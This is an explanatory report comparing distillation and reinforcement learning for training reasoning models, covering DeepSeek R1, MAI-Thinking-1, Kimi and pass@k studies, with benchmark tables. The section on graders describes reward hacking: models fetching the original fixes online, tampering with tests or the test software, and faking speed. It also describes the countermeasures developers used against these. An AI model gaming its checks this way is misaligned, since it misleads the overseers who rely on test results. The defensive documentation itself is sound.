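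R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages within a single trace. A grader that checks only the final answer does not penalise either problem. DeepSeek therefore first trained the released model, R1, on several thousand readable examples, a step called a cold start. Some of these examples were R1-Zero outputs that people had edited. The examples for a cold start need not come from another company's model.

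R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because DeepSeek's pretraining text included web pages with their answers. These pages may have made the base model better at mathematics, but they are unlikely to have taught it to reason at length. They probably contained few long reasoning traces, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model only in September 2024 and hid its reasoning from users.

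Mistral ran a similar experiment, described in *Magistral*, in which it trained Magistral Medium by reinforcement learning without any distilled reasoning traces. It started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which had already had ordinary fine-tuning as an assistant, so this was a less extreme test than R1-Zero.

### Rejection sampling

A developer can also use rejection sampling when it has no teacher model and its own model's success rate is very low. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the developer fine-tunes it on the correct ones, then repeats the process with the improved model.

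The disadvantage of reinforcement learning is the amount of computation it needs. If a student model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 10,000 problems on a given attempt, a thousand attempts at each, or ten million in total, would produce at least one correct solution to about 6,300 of them. A teacher model that gets 80% right would solve 8,000 with one attempt each. Using the teacher reduces sampling by a factor of roughly a thousand, but only in the first round, because the student's success rate rises after that.

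Microsoft AI uses a related method, which it calls self-distillation, to carry progress from one training run to the next. It gathers traces of a model's attempts during a reinforcement-learning run and fine-tunes a fresh copy of an earlier model on them. About a million traces were enough for the new copy to match the model trained in that run. Traces that ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as Guha and colleagues had found with teachers' traces. Traces from several late stages of a run worked better than traces from the final stage alone, perhaps because they were more varied.

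### Microsoft's model without distilled reasoning

MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, is a more recent test of whether a developer needs a teacher model. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI says it trained the model without distillation from any other company's models, put no synthetic text into pretraining, and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the web data. It started reinforcement learning from a model that had seen no reasoning traces, using the same kind of prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

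The technical report compares how weaker and stronger versions of the model handled the same problems. One AIME question asks for the sum of the three values of $k$ for which a certain function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker version used numbers in the question to guess where the minimum might lie, and answered 704. The stronger version derived four candidates (8, 32, 200 and 512), checked each, and discarded 512 because it gives only one positive point. The other three add up to 240, the correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, and they use pass@k to test this. Either way, the checking in this example did not come from a teacher's traces.

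Microsoft's comparison with other models from the first half of 2026 uses the scores that their developers published:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 | – | 53.4 | 65.4 |
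| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | – | 57.7 | 75.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. MAI-Thinking-1 also scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. It was close to the best models in mathematics and software repair, somewhat behind in science, and far behind at the command line. These models differ in size, data and training, so the gaps don't measure how much distillation would have helped.

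Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that it avoids distillation on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". It argues that a model trained to imitate a teacher remains tied to the teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Testing this would require comparing MAI-Thinking-1 with a model that differed only in having a teacher. Microsoft also has a commercial motive for avoiding distillation, since it sells to businesses that care where training data came from.

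Other models still had some influence on the model. Microsoft used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to score the quality of web pages about code, and used language models throughout its data preparation to extract questions, rewrite them and build exercises. This counts as synthetic data in the broad sense, though it gave the model no reasoning to copy. Microsoft may also have missed some reasoning traces in its web data, because people have posted so many online.

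Despite these qualifications, R1-Zero and MAI-Thinking-1 are good evidence that a developer doesn't need a teacher's reasoning traces to reach a high level in mathematics and code. Their developers both had strong base models and a lot of computing power. A developer with less of either would have more reason to use a teacher.

### A base model and computing power

Reinforcement learning starts from what the base model can already do, and building a strong base model takes a lot of data and computing power. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Microsoft used 30 trillion, plus 3.55 trillion in midtraining, and about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the main run.

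Reinforcement learning also needs computing power to generate rollouts, the model's attempts at each problem. Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning job ran on 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 (84%) generated text and 768 adjusted the weights. A single attempt could run to 128,000 tokens, so a full group of 128 attempts at one problem could reach about 16 million tokens, though most attempts are much shorter. The gap in computing power between American and Chinese developers matters directly at this stage.

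Much of Microsoft's method is meant to reduce this computation. Dropping a problem after 16 attempts avoids the other 112. Microsoft also capped each attempt at 8,000 tokens early in training and doubled the cap in stages, because a weak model rarely makes good use of a long trace. For most of training, a length penalty applied mainly to easy problems, so that the model used its tokens on hard ones.

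*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical commentary on Moonshot's 2026 report, describes how Kimi K3 reduces the hardware needed for much longer attempts. The model can handle a million tokens at once, and most of its layers store a fixed-size summary instead of a record that grows with every token. Partly for this reason, an experiment at the full million-token length fits on a few hundred chips.

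### Environments

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. Microsoft collected more than 5 million such pairs in science and mathematics, including over 550,000 in its hardest group. It takes much more preparation to train a model as an agent, which runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each task needs a working computer environment with the right files and programs, and a way to tell whether the model succeeded.

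Microsoft AI made its programming environments from changes that people had proposed to public software on the website GitHub. It looked for changes that fixed a reported problem and also added or altered tests. An AI agent then rebuilt the software as it had been before the fix. The software ran the tests twice, without the human fix and with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second became the main grader, and tests that passed both times checked that the model had not broken anything else. Most of the candidates dropped out along the way:

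| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes on GitHub | 102 million |
| Suitable changes linked to a reported problem | 4.87 million |
| Environment built successfully | 2.08 million |
| Usable test results | 745,452 |
| Environment and grader verified | 265,617 |

Even the verified environments often had vague instructions, such as "fix things", which left the model to guess what the hidden tests checked. Microsoft had an agent rewrite the poor instructions. For office work such as travel booking and inventory, the company used plain-English descriptions to generate more than 150 artificial environments with 130,000 tasks.

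Moonshot's figures are larger. *Kimi K2* describes a pipeline that produces tools, agents and tasks in both simulated and real environments. A year later, training and evaluating Kimi K3 used 51,219,741 sandboxes, according to the commentary on its report. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment that prevents a model from damaging anything outside it. The sandboxes started from 1,505,678 different saved images, or about 34 sandboxes per image.

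Running so many sandboxes requires a large computer system. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's. One unit has about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores, creates some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and has run about 380,000 at once. A single training job may need 32,000 sandboxes. The servers use ordinary processors, so running sandboxes doesn't take scarce AI chips away from training. The Chinese video company Kuaishou runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at a time, according to the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

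The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. Microsoft found that practice on science and mathematics also improved the model's programming and use of tools, but practice as an agent did not improve its science or mathematics. The programming environments gave the model only a command tool and a text editor, and none targeted command-line work. Microsoft offers this as context for the model's low Terminal-Bench score. The explanation is plausible, since the model did much better on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles its training tasks.

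### Graders that resist gaming

GRPO reinforces any attempt that scores well, even if it cheats. If seven attempts in a group of eight fail and one passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, and a model that finds a trick in one environment may soon use it in others.

Microsoft AI found three main kinds of cheating in its programming tasks. Because the tasks came from public projects, the model could search the internet for the original fix, so Microsoft cut off or restricted network access. The model could also find the fix in the project's saved history, so Microsoft deleted everything after the task's starting point. Finally, the model could tamper with the tests, so Microsoft hid the new tests until grading and restored any test files the model had changed. The model could still alter the testing software itself.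 Microsoft had no complete solution to that, so it uses other language models to monitor the attempts for signs of cheating.

Moonshot also designed its graders for Kimi K3 expecting the model to cheat. In one set of tasks, the model writes fast code for AI chips, and the grader penalises it for storing earlier inputs or lowering numerical precision to appear faster. A web page that doesn't build, or that only appears to work, scores zero.

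A grader can also be wrong when the model has done nothing dishonest. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time. In a group of eight attempts, two lucky guesses would get the same +1.73 as two real solutions. Microsoft rewrote most such questions to remove the options. It also looked for errors in its answer keys. When its strongest model rarely matched the key, a judge compared the model's most common answer with the key's, presented in random order. If the judge preferred the model's answer, Microsoft dropped the question.

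Tests can't measure whether a reply is helpful or safe. For these qualities, Microsoft trained a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people would prefer, and added other language models as judges. In one audit, the reward model gave 87.8% of the replies that broke Microsoft's safety policy a score of at least 3 out of 5. Adding the scores together would have rewarded many unsafe replies, so Microsoft gave the minimum score to any reply that failed the safety check. *Kimi K2* describes another approach, in which the model judges its own open-ended answers against written criteria.

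### Software for long runs

Attempts vary widely in length, so waiting for the slowest in each group would leave most of the chips idle. Large runs are therefore asynchronous, with some chips generating attempts while others adjust the weights. But an attempt may then come from an out-of-date copy of the model. Microsoft sends new weights to the generating chips after every five training steps, and discards an attempt if the copy that wrote it is more than eight updates old. The longest attempts, which are often at the hardest problems, are the most out of date.

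Small numerical errors can also ruin a training run. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the differences build up over thousands of steps. Several of Microsoft's early runs collapsed this way. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint often didn't help, because the damage had begun many steps before it became visible. Self-distillation let Microsoft keep the progress and restart from an undamaged model, and better numerical methods later made collapses less common.

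Agents add a further difficulty because each attempt has its own computer environment, or sandbox, that must survive interruptions. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to write, so Moonshot's software pauses it during the wait. According to the commentary on Kimi K3, saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. Moonshot also stopped using containers, a light form of isolation in which sandboxes share the host computer's core software, because aggressive agents crashed that software. Huang and colleagues describe a similar need at DeepSeek, where other work can take over the chips during a long attempt and the sandbox must keep its state until the chips are available again.

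A developer doesn't have to write all of this from scratch. Moonshot released its sandbox software, and *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, counts six permissively licensed engineering projects in the release. Microsoft built its text-generation system on SGLang, which is also free. Making these parts work together on thousands of chips for weeks still takes experienced engineers.

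### What an API subscription can supply

A paying customer of a stronger closed model can buy some of these things and not others.

| Requirement | What the subscription can supply |
|---|---|
| First successes | Worked solutions for a cold start |
| Base model | Some training text, but no weights |
| Rollouts | Nothing, since the model in training must write them |
| Environments | Tasks, code and tests, but no servers to run them on |
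| Graders | Judgements of answers that no test can check |
| Training software | Help with writing and debugging it |

Judging by the cold-start arithmetic, the subscription is most useful at the start. It also helps substantially with building environments. Microsoft relied on language models at almost every stage of building its environments, and a stronger model would presumably produce fewer broken environments and clearer instructions. A developer could also use an open-weight model, perhaps with more waste.

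Grading is the main way a closed model could keep contributing throughout reinforcement learning. Microsoft turned proof questions into questions with a definite answer because proofs are hard to grade without a stronger AI judge. A developer with access to such a judge could train on the proofs themselves. But grading 128 attempts at each of 10,000 problems would take 1.28 million requests, and training goes through many more problems than that. The developer could reduce the number of requests by having the stronger model grade a sample of attempts and training its own judge on the results.

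## Which does more for the same model, distillation or reinforcement learning?

For a small or medium-sized model, distillation from a much stronger teacher gives higher scores than reinforcement learning and takes far less computing power. The evidence is more limited for very large models, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger teacher to distill from.

### One base model, trained both ways

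DeepSeek ran the most direct comparison, on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, on problems in mathematics, code and science. The other copy was its 32-billion-parameter student, which had learned from R1's 800,000 examples. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
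|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model outscored the one trained by reinforcement learning on every test. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the latter's AIME score only to 60.0%, well below the distilled model's score from a single attempt. Reinforcement learning did improve the base model, bringing it level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation.

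The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning on a base model about 20 times as large as the student. In effect, DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning on a small model with reinforcement learning on a large model followed by distillation into the small one. A developer has to pay for both of those steps unless it can use somebody else's teacher, in which case it pays only for the distillation.

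### 920 solutions against thousands of training steps

A few months later, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, showed that a small amount of distillation can outperform reinforcement learning alone. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 write one solution to each. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers, and compared the result with three public models that other groups had trained from the same base using only reinforcement learning.

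| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 70.1 |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 89.2 |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 20.9 | 57.7 | 90.7 |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 68.0 |
| Distilled | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 93.8 |

HMMT is another high-school mathematics competition. The distillation run used 16 GPUs for less than three hours, or under 48 GPU-hours. Hu and colleagues estimate that a typical reinforcement-learning run uses more than 64 GPUs for more than 48 hours, or over 3,000 GPU-hours.

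Some of the gap comes from the set-up. The distilled model was trained only on old AIME papers, which must have helped on the new ones, though some of the other models were trained on part of the same collection. DAPO's low score on MATH-500 is largely due to answer format. Its training problems all had whole-number answers, so it learned to finish with a whole number whatever the question. On one problem it worked out the fraction 3/56 but gave an integer as its final answer. On a multiple-choice question about a planet's rotation, it correctly chose C but then answered "3". Neither point explains much of the wide lead on HMMT.

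The distilled model also reasoned differently from DAPO. Its solutions, like R1's, were full of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", while DAPO's followed numbered steps and rarely backtracked. When Hu and colleagues blocked the distilled model from producing these words, its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with DAPO's. In some solutions the model switched to Chinese where it would have written "but" or "wait", so it had evidently learned more than a set of English words.

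The base model and the models trained from it by reinforcement learning rarely used such words. This fits how reinforcement learning works, since it can reinforce a habit only if the habit appears in the model's own attempts.

### Telling new ability from better reliability

A score on single attempts can't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems or has become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, to tell the two apart. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give an example with three problems. Model A solves the first two 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time. Model B solves each of them half the time. Their expected scores are:

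| Attempts per problem (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 75% |
| 8 | 67% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 85% | 100% |

Model A scores higher with one attempt per problem, but B overtakes it with two. A's score barely rises after that, because the third problem is the only one it doesn't already solve reliably, and even 256 attempts give it only a 54% chance of solving that one.

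In practice, researchers draw some larger number of attempts $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to reinforcement learning in April 2025. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained versions behaved like model A. They led on a single attempt, and the untrained versions caught up and passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter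 Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version that another group had trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, and all 19 were among the 23.

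Lucky guesses could produce this pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, they found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Six problems is a small sample, but the pattern also held in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

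DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, by contrast, outscored its own base model at every value of k that Yue and colleagues tried. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, only helps a model find solutions already within its reach, while distillation can give it new ways of reasoning from the teacher.

Most of the drop in the table's 256-attempt score came late in training. By step 150, the model's single-attempt score had more than doubled, while its score at 256 attempts had fallen by less than a point. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, as the paper's settings suggest, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times by step 450. The drop may therefore be due as much to repeating a small training set as to reinforcement learning in general.

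### What a teacher has to bring

Yue and colleagues left open why R1's solutions widened the student's range. The student could have picked up R1's habits of reasoning, or it could have learned new mathematics. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these explanations, using a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had it attempt 7,500 training problems 256 times each and threw out every problem it never solved. QwQ-32B then wrote solutions to the rest, and the small model trained on up to four correct ones per problem. Since the small model could already solve all of these problems occasionally, the solutions should have taught it better habits and little new mathematics.

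This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base model overtook it when given many attempts, just as with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on the full 800,000 examples, did solve a wider range of problems than the base model. It solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge.

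The experiment supports a weaker claim than that. On a 30-problem exam, the difference between 70.0% and 56.7% is four problems. DeepSeek's student also saw at least 25 times as many examples, including hard problems of the kind that Kim and colleagues had removed. More practice or harder practice might explain the result just as well as new knowledge does. Still, a student seems to gain little besides reliability when its teacher only shows it better ways to do what it can already do.

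Kim and colleagues also suggest why reinforcement learning doesn't improve the model on the hardest problems. Problems on which every attempt fails don't affect the weights, so the easier ones in the batch determine how the model changes. The researchers report that the model got worse at some hard problems, but their numbers are too small to show this. The base model had solved 18 of the test problems between one and four times in 256 attempts, and after reinforcement learning three of these dropped to zero. If the unchanged base model had been sampled again, two or three of the 18 would probably have dropped to zero by chance. In the student trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, seven dropped to zero, which is harder to explain by chance.

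Another of their results counts against the view that reinforcement learning adds nothing. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by 0.8 points. Using correct solutions from the version trained by reinforcement learning instead raised accuracy by 11.6 points. If reinforcement learning had only made the base model's existing solutions more frequent, the two sets of solutions should have been about equally useful.

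### Dividing the gain in two

In *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the improvement is of each kind. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for 256 steps and looked at the problems each model had learned to solve in one attempt. They counted a problem as self-distillation, meaning more reliable use of an existing ability, if the model had solved it at least once in 16 attempts before this training, and as a capability gain if it had failed all 16.

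Every model made some capability gains, but self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size. The true share of capability gains is probably even smaller, because failing 16 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and its later success would then count as a capability gain.

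The same researchers found a way to increase the gains without a teacher's solutions. They had GPT-4o turn human-written solutions into hints that suggested an approach without giving away the solution. During reinforcement learning, the model received a hint only when all its attempts at a problem had failed. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 46.7% of the problems within 16 attempts, without hints at test time. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 30.0% and the base model 13.3%. When the model got hints on every problem during training, it did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning, presumably because it came to depend on them.

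### Replies, and what 2026 added

Critics of Yue and colleagues say that the training was too short, the problems too few and the models too small, and that pass@k is the wrong metric.

The evidence on longer training is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have stopped improving, but another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, ignoring formatting mistakes. The paper also examined 29 school-level word problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports a similar finding for Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model. Reinforcement learning raised its score by 2.1 points with one attempt and by nearly 5 points with 4 to 16 attempts, but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64.

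*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can help a model solve problems that its base model could not.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the measure itself. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem during training and one succeeds. Its success rate is then roughly one in eight, and its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is

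$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 further, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Most updates in ordinary reinforcement learning come from problems like this. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model learns to solve some problems for the first time.

Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model support this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the model's average score on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Sampling noise must account for part of these gains and losses.

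Chen and colleagues got a more telling result when they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its score at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on the hard tests. GRPO would provide no learning signal when every attempt fails, but Chen and colleagues score a wrong attempt at −1, which presumably pushes the model away from what it has already tried. So reinforcement learning without a teacher can widen the range of problems a model can solve, at least somewhat, if the developer chooses the right training problems.

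Another objection to pass@k is practical. Most users see one answer, so a model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts can't usefully solve it unless something can pick out the correct attempt. Training that raises the success rate from 0.3% to 90% gives users an ability they didn't have, even if pass@256 hardly changes. Yue and colleagues say they use the measure to find a model's limits, not to judge its usefulness.

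The evidence on larger models comes mainly from *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study that applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model. The paper reports that training began with a discovery phase, which widened the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer sharpening phase, which refined its performance within that range. The trillion-parameter model also learned from fewer samples than a 104-billion-parameter model and ended with higher scores.

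This partly reconciles the two sides, since both effects occur and a study that looks only at later training will mostly find sharpening. It doesn't settle whether the early gains are strictly new abilities. Tang and colleagues write that discovery unlocks "dormant" pathways, which suggests the pathways were already in the base model. Together, the 2026 results suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability, and that it extends a model's range by an amount that depends on the training problems, the length of the run and the base model.

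### Can a student pass its teacher?

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text trains a student to match the teacher's probabilities. A student that matched them perfectly would have the teacher's success rate, and the training would not improve it further. Measured results are mostly consistent with this. All the models distilled from R1 scored below it. The base model reached 74.2% after Kim and colleagues trained it on solutions from its reinforcement-learning version, which scored 74.8%.

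But developers rarely copy everything the teacher writes. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, 86.7% by majority vote, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student trained only on answers that win a vote or pass a check could in principle beat R1's average attempt. The improvement would then come from the vote or the check, which makes the method closely related to reinforcement learning. A student may also start from a better base model than its teacher did, or learn from several teachers with different strengths.

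R1 itself learned partly from another model, since its cold-start examples included edited solutions from R1-Zero. It scored higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench (65.9% against 50.0%) and slightly higher on AIME (79.8% against 77.9%), but lower on GPQA Diamond (71.5% against 75.8%). R1 went through further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning after the cold start, so imitation can't explain much of the improvement.

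In Interconnects, Lambert gives a commercial example. He recalls a time, probably around version 3.5, when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. He concludes that Chinese models trained on American outputs could in theory overtake American ones, though he thinks it unlikely. As Lambert also says, frontier laboratories keep some models for internal use, to generate training data. This weakens the example, because Sonnet may have beaten the Opus that customers could buy without beating the version it was distilled from.

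The first developer to reach a new capability cannot get there by distillation, because it has no stronger model to copy. When OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, it had no traces from an earlier one to use. DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning could produce this kind of reasoning without such traces. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it a month before o1, so its pretraining data could not have included a reasoning model's output. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o.

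Older models would have made poor substitutes for a reasoning teacher. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-4o two sample solutions, one from R1 and one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked it to write more in the same style. Its solutions were shorter than R1's and rarely showed the same changes of approach, though the length of the prompt may partly explain this. Hu and colleagues suggest that people could write the few examples needed, so a developer without a teacher has options besides reinforcement learning, as does one who can improve pretraining. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own comparison that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

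### From small models to the frontier

Experiments have found a large advantage for distillation over reinforcement learning in models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, but there are reasons to think the advantage shrinks as models get larger. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no real improvement on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters and above. It later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which suggests that pretraining on a lot of mathematics can partly make up for a small size.

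The scores of R1-Zero and R1 give a rough estimate of how much more distillation could do than reinforcement learning for a large model. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, by reinforcement learning alone. If the same base model had instead been trained to copy R1 perfectly, it would have scored 79.8%. That is a difference of about 2 points, whereas the 32-billion-parameter model gained more than 25 from copying R1 imperfectly. In programming, the difference for the large model would have been about 16 points on LiveCodeBench. Distillation seems to help most when a model could not have got far without a teacher, which depends on the subject as well as the model's size.

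The claim that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's range is harder to apply to frontier models. Kim and colleagues used models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues used models of up to 32 billion. Nath and colleagues included a 72-billion-parameter model but trained it for only 256 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. All three studies used problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that an agent that acts, gets a response from its environment and tries again might find solutions outside its base model's range, but none of these studies tested that.

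## How do developers now combine the two methods?

Many developers now train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge them into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, a teacher scores each token of the student's own attempts.

### A reward for every token

*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes the procedure. The student writes an attempt, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it chose. The teacher then processes the finished attempt and gives its own probability for each of those tokens. This takes little compute because the teacher doesn't have to write anything. A training step then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

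This training minimises the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ are from the teacher's $\pi_T$. At each position in the text, it is a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. It is called "reverse" because the sum is weighted by the student's probabilities. Ordinary distillation minimises the forward version, which is weighted by the teacher's.

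Take the vocabulary of "cold", "fever" and "piano" again, with the same teacher and half-trained student. The reward for writing a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's:

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Reward if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.18 |
| fever | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.67 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.30 | −3.40 |

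The student writes "cold" half the time, "fever" a fifth of the time and "piano" the rest, so its average reward is about −0.80. The reverse KL divergence is the negative of the average reward, or about +0.80, so raising the average reward lowers the divergence by the same amount. The method can therefore be read as reinforcement learning with a reward at every token.

The change to the software is small. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, while on-policy distillation uses each token's own reward instead. On-policy distillation also needs only one attempt per problem, because it doesn't compare attempts within a group.

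In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student model gets a word problem about ice cubes in a frying pan and does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The heaviest penalties fall on the tokens that begin the mistaken phrases. The final answer is wrong but gets no penalty, because it follows predictably from the reasoning before it.

### How much computation it saves

The best-known figures come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which improved a small Qwen3 model in two ways from the same starting point. Thinking Machines Lab quotes them:

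| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave higher scores than reinforcement learning and used 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many. That figure excludes the earlier fine-tuning and the training of the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model that Alibaba already had.

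Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Fine-tuning on 400,000 examples had brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and on-policy distillation raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimated by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used about a ninth as much computation as fine-tuning would have if the examples already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher model still had to generate them. The reduction would have been larger if fine-tuning had levelled off before 70%.

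Thinking Machines Lab's largest figure, a 50- to 100-fold saving in computation, comes from a different kind of test. The company trained a base model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the same base model. Distillation reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation came close to that score even when it trained on a single mathematics problem. But the saving applies only to copying a skill that reinforcement learning has already found. As the company points out, reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on the search, which has to be done before there is a teacher to copy.

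### Specialists first, then one model

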